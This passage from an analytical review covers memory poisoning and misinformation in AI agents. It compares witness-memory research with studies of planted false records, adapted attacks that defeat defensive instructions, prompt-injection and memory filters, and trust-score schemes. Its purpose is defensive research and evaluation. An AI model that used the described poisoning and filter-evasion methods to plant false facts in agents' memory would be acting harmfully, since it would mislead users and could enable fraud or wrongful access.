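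Larger groups were not always more persuasive. When agents simply agreed, the share of changed answers rose from about 37% with one other agent to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. In groups with roles, the effect peaked at six agents and then fell. With nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they had alone. The researchers think that large, coordinated groups made the models suspicious, but they did not test this explanation. The mix of roles also changed with group size, which could have affected the result.

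Training can make a model too resistant to other agents. After training only on examples of resisting a false consensus, Llama3.1-8B changed 18.2% of its correct answers when a group with roles supported a falsehood, down from 99.5%. But when the other agents gave the right answer, it abandoned its own correct answer 38.5% of the time. Adding training examples in which the group was helpful reduced that rate to 1.1%, while the share of correct answers changed by a false consensus rose from 18.2% to 21.5%.

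### A changed answer or a changed record

A person who agrees with a group in public may privately remember the event correctly. Gabbert and colleagues tested their witnesses alone to reduce the pressure to agree, although a witness may still repeat a partner's detail out of trust. Researchers can separately measure an agent's answer during the conversation, the record it saves, and its answer in a later session. An agent could tell a group that Dana is an administrator but still save the correct record, or it could reject the claim and later save a summary that repeats it without the objection.

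In the group study, the researchers also had the model's conversation summarised, then gave it the summary and asked the question again. When the other agents had simply agreed, GPT-5 changed 27.4% of its correct answers during the conversation but only 3.0% after reading the summary. For Llama3.1-8B, the share rose from 61.7% to 85.1%. The researchers did not report how many summaries contained the falsehood, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 wrote more accurate summaries or ignored false ones.

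The published results for summaries of conversations with roles are unreliable. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong on its own. If it then changed 1.7% of its correct answers, as reported, its error rate could be at most

17.6% + 0.017 × 82.4% = 19.0%

but the reported rate is 39.3%. The figures for simple agreement do not have this problem, and they also suggest that GPT-5 was mostly going along with the group.

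### Claims absorbed in the background

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, measured the saved records themselves. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source system for personal agents that can check email, news or social media on a schedule while the user is away. These checks ran in the same session as the user's conversations, so the agent could read a false claim that the user never saw and later use it to answer the user's question.

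The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and posted false claims there. The claims recommended software versions with known security flaws, promoted risky financial services or cited academic papers that didn't exist. The posts presented these claims as information rather than giving commands. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts.

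The researchers varied whether the post came from a moderator or an ordinary user, and whether the comments below it all supported the claim or included at least one doubt. When the agents answered a related question in the same session, agreement in the comments mattered more than who had written the post. A moderator's post had much less effect when at least one comment expressed doubt, while an ordinary user's post was still quite persuasive if every comment supported it.

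With both cues present, the five agents gave misleading answers 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for the most sceptical to 61% for the boldest. Adding a web search tool made little difference to these rates, partly because the agents did not always use it.

In this experiment, a doubtful comment both breaks the consensus and gives the agent a reason to question the claim. Testing a post with no comments would help separate these effects. Supportive comments also repeat the claim, so part of the apparent effect of agreement could come from repetition, as in the tests with duplicate tables.

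To study lasting memories, Zhang and colleagues used only posts with both cues. After some unrelated tasks, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned. The requests ranged from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the whole session, and none mentioned the false claim. The researchers checked whether the agent had saved the claim, then asked a related question in a new session. They ran the experiment once with agents directed to the false post and once with that post among 19 harmless ones. The table gives the results without web search.

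| Request to save | False post only: claim saved | False post only: misled later | Among 19 others: claim saved | Among 19 others: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit review of the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

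Without a request to save, the agents read the false claims but saved none of them, and no agent gave a misleading answer in the new session, which makes this row a useful baseline. In the other rows, some agents saved the claim but still answered correctly later. After an explicit review of the session, agents directed to the false post used the saved claim about 83% of the time (75.6/91.1), assuming that every misleading answer came from a saved claim. When the harmless posts were also present, this fell to about 62% (17.8/28.9). The harmless posts seem to have made agents less likely to use a saved claim, but their main effect was to make agents less likely to save it.

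Web search helped more in the new session than in the original one. After an explicit review, web search reduced the rate of misleading answers from 75.6% to 42.2% for agents directed to the false post. The experiments used one model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A later version removes uneventful background checks from the session's transcript, which might lower these rates.

The storage experiments can't show whether agreement makes an agent more likely to save a claim, because every post in them had a moderator's backing and unanimous support. The finding that agreement matters most applies only to answers given in the same session. Researchers could test whether agreement affects storage by giving agents the same post with supportive comments, one doubtful comment or no comments, then comparing the saved records. They would also need to check whether the agents saved the doubt,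 since consolidation can drop it.

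## Hedged and confident wording

Consolidation can remove both a claim's source and its hedges, which are words that signal uncertainty, such as "may", "probably" or "I think". If an agent then treats a rumour about Dana as a fact and lets her delete customer records, the cause could be either the missing source or the missing hedges.

### Confident and hesitant witnesses

People pay close attention to how sure an informant seems. Wright, Memon and colleagues report in *When Eyewitnesses Talk* that researchers have studied relative confidence more than any other reason for trusting someone else's memory over one's own. In their example, three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Two first thought he was alone. The third, who was more confident, remembered an accomplice, and after they discussed it, the other two came to believe this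 too. The FBI now thinks the "accomplice" was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day.

Experiments have found the same effect. Thorley and Kumar (2017), in *Eyewitness susceptibility to co-witness misinformation is influenced by co-witness confidence*, showed people a video of a crime and gave some of them a statement in which another witness blamed an innocent bystander. People were more likely to blame the bystander themselves when the witness sounded confident. According to the University of Liverpool, those who blamed the bystander were only moderately confident in their answer, so some may have been going along with the statement.

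In *The Confident Co‐witness*, Goodwin, Hannah and colleagues (2017) had people discuss a robbery video with a co-witness who followed a script. Confident co-witnesses led people to report more of the scripted details, whether true or false, and people still reported them when questioned alone. People's confidence in their own memories also came to resemble the co-witness's.

In ordinary speech, source and confidence are harder to separate. Saying "I saw it" gives a source and also commits the speaker to the claim. In *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, Mahr and Csibra (2021) found that the more people believed a statement, the more responsible they held the speaker if it turned out to be false, whichever source the speaker had given.

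### One false record in seven wordings

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, varied source and wording separately in an agent that controlled access to company resources. The agent could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it without deciding if it could not tell what access the person had. The requests came from Alice, a fictional employee with viewer access, the lowest of four levels, but the agent's memory listed her as an admin, the third level. Kwon put this false record directly into the context of five models, in seven wordings, and counted the requests each model wrongly granted.

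| Wording of the false record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, from "a user" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, from an official system | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
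| "Never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hedged wording in the record prevented most wrong grants. Naming a source made a difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was more cautious when the claim came from a user.

The repeated figure of 81% comes from the mix of requests. A model that fully believed the record would treat Alice as an admin. It would wrongly grant her requests for editor and admin access, but it would still refuse requests that only an owner could make, and granting a viewer's request would not be an error. The rate of wrong grants is therefore

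share of requests that the false level unlocks × share of those that the model grants

Each of the five models handled the same 72 requests, of which about 58 (81%) needed editor or admin access. With a flat record, every model granted all of those requests, so every model's rate was 81%. When the record was a claim from a user, Haiku granted about 58% of those requests. In another test, Kwon used one request for each level above viewer, and the rate for flat records was 67% because the false level unlocked two of the three. The identical rates show that all five models accepted the flat record completely, but they aren't five independent estimates of how often a false record succeeds, and the 81% applies only to this list of requests.

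To check whether the models were simply inclined to grant requests, Kwon tested three of them with Alice as a real admin whose record falsely called her a viewer. When the record stated this without hedging, all three wrongly denied every request. Hedging the record prevented this for Sonnet and Llama, but GPT-4o mini still denied the requests.

Hedges were less effective in a second task, in which the agent approved expenses against a budget figure that was too high. All the flat versions led to wrong approvals in 38% of cases, again the highest rate possible. When the record gave the budget as "probably around" that figure, Sonnet still wrongly approved 33%, perhaps because an approximate budget can seem large enough. A note that nobody had reconciled the figure with the accounts reduced the rate to between 0% and 5% in all five models.

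This test directly measures how wording affects the use of a planted fact, because the false claim stayed the same while its wording changed. But it is a small test by a single author, with invented scenarios and, in most of the experiments, one fictional employee. The models always gave the same answer to the same input, so the percentages describe only these requests and don't estimate how often agents make such mistakes in practice. Other research also suggests that models respond to how confidently a claim is worded. *SWAY* (2026), which examines how the wording of a user's claim affects whether models agree with it, cites earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" changed models' answers.

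### The weakness of "reportedly"

Some hedges had almost no effect. When the record said that Alice was "reportedly" an admin, four of the five models made exactly as many wrong grants as with a flat statement, and Llama made them 68% of the time. Kwon compared three kinds of hedge, each in three wordings. Depending on the model, the average rate of wrong grants was 0–13% for "probably", "may" and "might", 0–27% for notes that nobody had checked the claim, and 27–54% for hearsay such as "reportedly" and "someone said".

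The same phrase could also have opposite effects on different models. In another test, where the highest possible rate of wrong grants was 85%, "I heard" led Sonnet to make none and Llama to reach the full 85%. "Sources say" led all three models tested to reach 85%.

Kwon then read the explanations that models gave when they granted a request despite the word "reportedly". Sonnet's explanations mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of 19 cases. Those from GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned it, and sometimes repeated the claim without the hedge. Sonnet may have detected the uncertainty but treated the evidence as good enough, although a model's explanation does not always reflect how it reached a decision.

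More capable models generally gave more weight to hedges. GPT-5.4 made no wrong grants after "probably", "may" or "might", and 5% on average after hearsay. GPT-5.4 mini also made none after those three words, but its rate after hearsay was 41%. Qwen3 30B, a small open model, ignored the hedges.

People sometimes overlook this kind of hedge too. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence* (Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues, 2018), participants were told that strangers had done something bad, such as bullying an apprentice. Some of the claims included a word such as "allegedly". A separate group rated the hedged claims as less trustworthy than the others (5.70 versus 6.65 on an 11-point scale), but the first group disliked the strangers about as much whether or not the claim was hedged.

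Li and Fu (2026), in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, found the opposite with 182 Chinese students. The students rejected 55.1% of false claims that named a specific source and gave exact numbers, and 73.7% when the source was vague, such as "some experts". The study used only five claims, and neither it nor Baum and colleagues' study tested memory for an event. The results may differ because Li and Fu asked whether each claim was true, which may have drawn attention to its weak source, whereas Baum and colleagues asked what participants thought of a person. Kwon's agent was more like Baum's participants, because it had to act on the claim and nobody asked it whether the claim was true.

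### How hedges disappear from memory

Kwon also tested whether memory systems make claims sound more certain. Kwon gave casual remarks about Alice's promotion to mem0 and LangMem, two products that rewrite conversations into short facts. According to Kwon, both products turned every hedged remark into an unqualified statement, while a store that kept messages word for word changed none of them.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The published remarks were informal but stated outright that Alice was now an admin, so the products had no "probably" or "I think" to remove. Kwon's score instead measured whether the stored record had lost words indicating who was speaking, such as "said" or "user". The word-for-word store labeled every message "user", so its score was bound to be zero.

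Storing the original message word for word didn't protect most of the models either. Four of the five made as many wrong grants as they did with the rewritten facts, while Sonnet made none. The message contained no explicit hedge, so Sonnet may have been reacting to the speaker label or the chatty tone. If it was the label, sources matter more than the first experiment suggests.

A test of a third product, Zep, provides better evidence that hedges disappear, because it used claims that really were hedged. Kwon gave Zep claims about 12 fictional people. Zep never turned a "probably" claim into a flat fact, but it turned rumours into flat facts in 11 of 12 cases and dropped the source of an attributed claim in all 12. Zep also kept the original messages, so an agent could in principle find the hedged version, but a search by meaning would not favour it. The search method used in Kwon's mem0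 tests gave versions with "probably" and "might" similarity scores of 0.91 and 0.92 to the flat claim (1 means identical), about the same as a flat paraphrase (0.90).

Outside memory systems, language models also tend to add certainty when they rewrite text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical person's did, though people agreed only weakly with each other. The paraphrases changed the certainty of 38–64% of the scientific sentences and 24–38% of the medical ones. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often in the medical texts.

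Private facts about a user may resemble the radiology findings, which describe one patient whom the model knows nothing about. Belem and colleagues suggest that this lack of knowledge could explain why the models changed medical sentences less often. But they also tested the related idea that models strengthen scientific claims they already believe, and found no meaningful connection between the models' beliefs and the strengthening.

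The medical sentences became more certain with repeated rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An agent that rewrites its whole memory every night, like the one in Zou's experiment, could gradually come to record a suspicion as a fact in the same way, although Belem and colleagues did not test a memory store.

### A promotion that was later reversed

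A memory stored as fact, without a hedge, can cause harm even when there is no attacker. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice has become an admin, followed by unrelated messages. By the time Alice made her requests, she was a viewer again. When the conversation also mentioned that she had lost admin access, mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and Sonnet wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the old promotion as a fact, and Sonnet wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

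The agent treats this outdated fact the same way as a planted one. In Kwon's published examples, the mem0 record includes the approximate date of the promotion, so a reader can at least tell how old the information is. The LangMem record dates the promotion to "last week", which will still sound recent months later.

### Labels, instructions and a second source

Kwon tested four remedies. A good remedy should stop the agent from acting on false records but not from acting on true ones, so the table shows both kinds of error. The tests used different requests, and the figures for preserved hedges come from a separate experiment with a lower starting rate.

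| Remedy | False record: wrong grants | True record: needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% |
| A label marking the record "unverified" | 18–77%, depending on the model | 0–74% |
| An instruction to distrust the record | 0% | 100% |
| Hedges preserved when writing the record | 10%, down from 45% | 0% |
| A staff directory to check | 0% | 0% |

The label was unreliable. It reduced wrong grants to 18% for Sonnet but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When mem0 had written the false records, the label reduced wrong grants for every model, but they still ranged from 28% to 52%, compared with 72% without the label.

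Kwon's explanation is that models treat a label as separate from the claim and ignore it, whereas "probably" changes the claim itself. That doesn't fit all the results. Sonnet made no wrong grants when the record included a statement that the claim was unverified, but its wrong-grant rate was 52% with a label on a mem0 record. The mem0 records often included dates and other details, which may have made them more convincing.

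The instruction to distrust the record prevented every wrong grant, but only because the agent stopped making decisions. It told the agent to escalate any request that depended on Alice's stored access level. The agent had no other information about her, so it escalated every request, even when the record was correct. The instruction could be useful as an emergency stop, but the agent gains nothing from remembering Alice's access level while following it.

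A label or instruction that applies to every record doesn't help the agent tell true records from false ones. Hedges preserved in the records can help if people tend to hedge the claims they are less sure about. When Kwon told the model that writes the memory to keep any doubt or attribution in the original statement, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Confident statements were still recorded as confident, and the agent continued to act on them.

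Similar instructions worked less well in tests by Belem and colleagues. Models told to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty still altered the certainty in 40.1% of scientific paraphrases, down from 50.6%. These changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the instructions mostly removed the bias towards certainty but left many individual errors.

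Preserving hedges also does little to protect against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can write a confident lie. When Kwon attributed the false record to each of four invented authorities, all five models had a wrong-grant rate of 83%, apparently the highest possible in that test.

The fourth remedy gave the agent a staff directory that listed Alice's true level. The three models tested made the right decision every time, granting the requests she was entitled to make and denying the rest. But the directory was always correct, so the test does not show what happens when the second source is also outdated or false. Kwon concludes that an agent should never depend on a single memory for important decisions.

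### When a source label makes a difference

The finding that sources hardly matter seems to contradict other research. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour government agencies over social media users as sources. In the MemProbe tests, the memory systems that kept the most information about sources also handled misinformation best.

Part of the disagreement may come from the sources Kwon chose. With the flat statement alone, the models already granted access wrongly in every possible case, so naming an official system could not increase the rate. Naming a source could only lower it, and "a user" gives little reason for caution. None of the sources had an obvious motive to lie, unlike the driver's lawyer in Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment. A claim from Alice, who wanted the access, would have been a better test.

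The two studies also measured different things. Schuster and colleagues measured changes in the probability of an answer, while Kwon recorded only the final decision. Suppose an agent grants a request whenever it is at least 60% sure that the person has access. If it is 90% sure of a flat claim with no source and 75% sure of the same claim from a user, it grants the request both times, even though the source lowered its confidence. If adding "probably" lowers its confidence to 45%, it refuses the request.

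Another possible explanation is that source labels help a model choose between two rival claims but have little effect when there is only one. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study always saw two conflicting tables, whereas Kwon's agent usually had a single record. The staff directory experiment fits this explanation, because models that had ignored the source of a single claim followed the directory when it contradicted the record. But Kwon had told them that the directory was authoritative and that they should check the record against it, so they may have just been following instructions.

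Nobody appears to have tested this explanation in an agent's memory. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in a design that would suit such a test. Some prompts attribute an answer to a single source, such as the user or an expert, while others give conflicting answers from a university professor and the user. The claims appear directly in the conversation, so nothing is stored in or retrieved from memory.

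A test with a memory store could use invented colleagues, some with one record of their access and others with two conflicting records. Researchers would vary the source and the hedging separately, and include some sources that a careful person would distrust, such as a colleague vouching for their own access. They would record the agent's decision and how likely it thinks each access level is. If the explanation is right, the source should affect decisions mainly when two records conflict, while hedging should affect them in both cases.

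## Warnings and checks before a fact is stored or used

A witness can hear a warning before a misleading account or after it, just before the memory test. An agent can read a warning before it opens a document, and software can check a claim before the agent stores it or acts on it. Any of these protections can let a false claim through or block a true one, and researchers have measured the first kind of error much more carefully than the second.

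### Warning a witness

Greene, Flynn and Loftus ran the first experiment on warnings in 1982, according to *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014). People saw pictures of a burglary and read a report that contained false details. Some learned, before or after reading, that the police cadet who wrote the report was inexperienced. Only the warning given before reading reduced the misinformation effect, and it did not eliminate the effect. Karanian and colleagues report that people who received this warning also spent longer reading the report, so they may have noticed more errors.

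Late warnings worked better in more recent experiments. Blank and Launay pooled 155 results from 25 publications in which the warning came immediately before the memory test. On average, the warning cut the misinformation effect by more than half, which would shrink the 15.5-point effect from the fifth 1978 experiment to under 8 points. But results varied widely. Higham et al. (2017) list experiments in which a late warning removed the effect and others in which a robust effect remained.

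A warning just before the test can't restore a lost memory, so its success suggests that the original detail often survives alongside the false one. But on a test with two choices, a warned person can also answer correctly by ruling out the one they only heard about. When people had taken a memory test before reading a misleading account, a warning soon after the account reduced the harm, but it didn't help when the warning and the final test came 24 hours later.

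Warnings also differ in how specific they are. The vaguest say only that an account may contain mistakes. Others say that it does contain mistakes, or that none of the right answers on the test appeared in it. The most specific name the false detail, which almost eliminated the effect of the misinformation in a 1993 experiment. Explaining the whole purpose of the experiment also seems to work particularly well. Specific warnings work better even against information that has already been corrected, although *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that some of its influence remained.

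Unlike a general warning, discrediting a source gives people a reason to doubt one informant, without telling them which details are wrong. In Dodd and Bradshaw's experiments, people knew about the driver's lawyer before they read the false details. Blank and Launay describe a 2005 study by Echterhoff, Hirst and Hussy in which people learned only afterwards that an account was the driver's own version in court. Learning this late also reduced the misinformation effect substantially, and questioning a source's competence worked about as well as questioning its neutrality.

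A general warning can achieve very little. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) analysed the answers of 298 people who had watched four similar videos of surveillance missions, then a recorded account of the first mission. Half then read a warning that reports sometimes include mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory. On a multiple-choice test, the warning lowered acceptance of entirely new false details from 24.5% to 15.5%, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. It made almost no difference when the false detail came from one of the other three videos (17% without the warning, 15.5% with it), or when people had to recall the details without answer options.

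One reason may be that the misinformation did little damage even without the warning. People who weren't warned answered correctly on 58.5% of the control items that the account mentioned only in general terms, and on 56–58% of the items on which it misled them.

Warnings can also make people reject true information. In earlier experiments that Smołka and Rubínová discuss, warned people rejected some details that the doubtful source had reported correctly, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. Blank and Launay found that warnings hardly lowered accuracy on control items, but these are usually details that the source never specifically mentioned, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how many of the source's true statements people reject. For an agent, the equivalent measure would be how many genuine updates it rejects.

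### Warning a model about a document

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four early warnings for agents. The first was a plain instruction not to follow requests in outside content to save memories. The second was a similar instruction that an automatic process had improved over many trials. The third tagged outside text as untrusted and added a strict reminder to the model not to save anything from it. The fourth combined the plain instruction with tags.

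The table shows how often models that managed their own memory saved fabricated memories about the user. In each pair, the first figure is for the original attack and the second is for an attack that the researchers adapted to the defence.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Improved instruction | Tags and reminder | Instruction and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8 / 93.2% | 0 / 2.6% | 69.6 / 84.0% | 16.0 / 26.4% |
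| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 1.8 / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4 / 96.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

The same warning could work much better on one model than on another. The plain instruction stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly any on GPT-5.4. Tags worked well for GPT-5.5 but not for GPT-5.4, so a developer can't assume that a defence will still work after an upgrade to the next version of a model.

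The improved instruction was the best defence against the original attack, but the adapted attack raised Kimi K2.6's rate from 6.2% to 64.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro's to 25.2% (21.8% in the researchers' discussion). For memories aimed at the agent's actions, Kimi K2.6's rate also rose, from 2.5% to 37.5%.

In several cases, the adapted attack did worse than the original. For example, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 21.0% to 6.6% against the plain instruction. Searching for a better attack evidently doesn't always produce one, so a low rate in the table doesn't prove that a more persistent attacker would fail.

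Pulipaka and colleagues checked that the two instructions did not stop models from saving memories when the user asked directly. That check did not cover true facts that arrive in documents. A model that fully followed the reminder about tagged text would never save a supplier's new address from the supplier's own letter.

The researchers also tried detecting attacks instead of warning the model. They trained simple classifiers to detect attacks from a model's internal activity. After training on as few as 125 documents, the classifiers ranked a poisoned document above a clean one more than 95% of the time. A classifier trained on one model did no better than chance on another unless the researchers first aligned the two models' internal representations. Even with alignment, it succeeded only 74–85% of the time for nearly all pairs of models.

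### Checking each record

Software can also check a record without prompting the main model to be careful. Gao and colleagues compared a dozen such defences. The table gives the share of planted answers for some of them, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | All cases | One record states the falsehood | Several records imply it | One record applies under a later condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
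| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Weighting by source reliability | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter for unusual content | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check at writing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge at writing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Source weighting, filter and consistency check | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check is a mechanical form of discrepancy detection. It compares a new record with each trusted memory and calculates

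risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

where a is the overlap in words, s indicates a mismatch in something like an email address or web domain, and u indicates wording such as "replace" or "switch". If the highest risk exceeds 0.58, the system rejects the record.

A record that shares no words with any trusted memory scores at most 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, so it always gets into the store. The check therefore can't protect facts the agent doesn't already know. It also has trouble with conditional rules and with falsehoods that several records imply together, because each record may agree with everything in the store. The language model used as a judge was better at catching conditional rules but missed more of the direct falsehoods.

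At retrieval, source weighting multiplies each record's relevance by 1 for trusted background notes, 0.7 for the user's messages, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. A false tool result with a relevance of 0.9 would therefore score 0.36. But the agent retrieves three records, so it would still retrieve the false one unless at least three others scored higher. The weight has no effect after retrieval, so the model may trust the false record as much as any other. Weighting helped most when the falsehood depended on several records, probably because leaving out one of them could be enough to make it fail.

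Combining defences helped less than it might have in those cases. On their own, the consistency check, the filter and the weighting left 44%, 39% and 33% of the planted answers that came from several records. If they had worked independently, the combination would have left

0.44 × 0.39 × 0.33 × 51.7% ≈ 3%

but the actual figure was 11.6%. The three defences seem to have stopped many of the same attacks and missed many of the same ones.

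In these tests, the combined defences appear to reduce accuracy only slightly when there are no planted records, from 94.4% with no defence to 93.8%. But these runs could not show whether the consistency check and the filter would wrongly reject genuine updates, because both let the trusted background notes straight into the store and the runs contained no other updates.

In a separate test, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of rejecting legitimate updates. They removed a necessary fact from the background notes and supplied it later as an update. With a rule that rejected every update, the agent's accuracy was only 2.2%. They don't report this test for the other defences, but they tuned the adjustable ones to keep about 85% of harmless records, which implies losing roughly 15%.

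A filter that looked only for statistically unusual text lowered accuracy to 61.3% and still allowed a planted-answer rate of 58.6%. Genuine records often contain web addresses and settings that look odd, while planted ones tend to read like ordinary prose.

### Planted facts that contain no command

Many companies already use filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such filters also protect memory. Its test suite, MPBench, has 3,240 attacks of six kinds and 2,997 harmless inputs. Some attacks have visible signs, such as an order to remember something. Others contain only a plausible false fact or a made-up record of an earlier success, which the agent saves because it looks useful.

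PromptArmor, the best of four filters, caught 84.4% of attacks with visible signs but only 42.5% of those without, and it raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 51.7% of attacks with visible signs and 18.3% of those without. DataFilter flagged 53.3% of harmless inputs but only 23.0% of attacks. After retraining on memory attacks, PIGuard caught both kinds at nearly the same rate, but it caught fewer than half of each, and its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

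Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 documents and 100 of them contain an attack. PromptArmor, which caught 67.7% of attacks overall, would flag about 68 of those and 999 harmless documents, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

The agent's design mattered more than most of the filters. Dash and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in two agent systems. OpenClaw saved 8.3% of the plausible false facts, and 5.9% of those saved affected a later session. HERMES, which saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, saved 64.5%, and 42.1% of those affected a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall attack success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES.

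Dash and colleagues conclude that agents need narrower rules about what they may save, records of where each entry came from, and checks on entries after they are saved. They did not test these proposals. A more cautious agent may also save fewer true facts.

### Do models use trust scores?

One proposal goes beyond recording a source and gives it a score. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory system that several agents share. With every record, it stores which agent wrote it, how that agent connected, how trustworthy the agent was at the time, and any later changes. In the system's tests, an agent's trust score was

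t = α / (α + β)

where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad behaviour, such as contradicting earlier records. A new agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, for a score of 0.67. The system stops an agent from writing or deleting records if its score falls below 0.3.

In simulations with 200 operations per agent, honest agents ended with scores of about 0.95, and an agent that planted falsehoods ended with 0.05. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations and then planted falsehoods for 100. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, low enough for the system to block it.

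By then it could have done a lot of damage. The formula means that β/α = (1 − t)/t. This ratio was about 0.11 when the agent turned bad and 3.02 at the end, and the system blocks an agent at 2.33. If every false record added the same amount to β, the agent reached that point after

(2.33 − 0.11) / (3.02 − 0.11) ≈ 0.76

of its 100 bad operations, or about 76 false records. An attacker who wants to redirect a payment needs only one.

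The score also describes the agent rather than the claim, so an honest agent that summarises a poisoned document would save the falsehood with a score of about 0.95. The simulations measured only whether scores separated good agents from bad ones, not whether the scores would change the answers of a model reading the records.

Other studies provide some evidence that models can use information about where a record came from. Schuster and colleagues found that named sources affected which of two conflicting tables models chose, whereas Kwon found that warning labels on a single record often had no effect. The tags that Pulipaka and colleagues tested changed what some models saved, but the tags came with an explicit order not to save anything. Gao and colleagues' source weights affected only which records the model received.

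A simple test of whether a model uses trust scores would be to show it the same records with the scores, without them, and with the scores shuffled. If shuffling the scores did not change its answers, the model would not be using them. Software could still act on the scores, for example by blocking an agent with a low score from changing a payment record.

### Whole messages or short facts?

Later checks can use only the information the store has kept. Kwon's experiments and the MemProbe tests support keeping the original wording, because rewriting removed sources and sometimes expressions of doubt. But in Gao and colleagues' tests, stores of whole passages were the most vulnerable and stores of separate facts the least for all ten models.

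These results conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues made separate facts by splitting passages into sentence-like pieces, apparently without rewording them, so they compared long records with short ones. Kwon and the MemProbe researchers compared original text with rewritten text. Gao and colleagues' agent also retrieved three records in either format, so whole passages usually gave the model more text.

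The tests also scored systems differently. Gao and colleagues counted planted answers, so a system that lost the planted record did well. MemProbe included updates that the agent should have accepted, which exposed systems such as Mem0 that lost information. If every update had been false, some of these systems' failures would have looked like resistance to misinformation. Gao and colleagues don't report each format's accuracy without planted records, which would show whether storing separate facts also lost more true information.

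Different tasks and formats could therefore explain the whole conflict, but nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could build four stores, one for each combination of record length (long or short) and wording (original or rewritten). They would retrieve the same number of words from each store and present equal numbers of true and false updates. If the explanation is right, short records should reduce planted answers mainly by returning less of the planted text, and original wording should help the agent tell true updates from false ones.

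In the meantime, a system could search short facts, link each one to its original message, and open that message before any important action. This uses more storage and takes longer. It also isn't enough by itself, because most of the models in Kwon's study acted on a false claim even when they had the original message.

### A change of bank details

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. Its memory store contains one supplier's account number, which a clerk confirmed by phone last year. An email then arrives with an invoice and a notice that the supplier has changed banks. The email could be genuine or an attempt to steal the payment, and even a fraudulent email may contain no suspicious wording.

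| Stage | Check | Evidence for it | Cost if the change is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Software marks the email as outside text and records the sender and date | Tags reduced saving sharply for some models but not others | None, unless the mark also forbids saving |
| Writing | Software compares the two account numbers and saves the new one as unconfirmed, with the original message | The consistency check stopped most direct falsehoods | The new number can't be used yet |
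| Confirmation | A clerk calls the supplier on a phone number that the company had before the email | Kwon's agents made no errors when they could check a correct directory | A phone call, and a delay if nobody answers |
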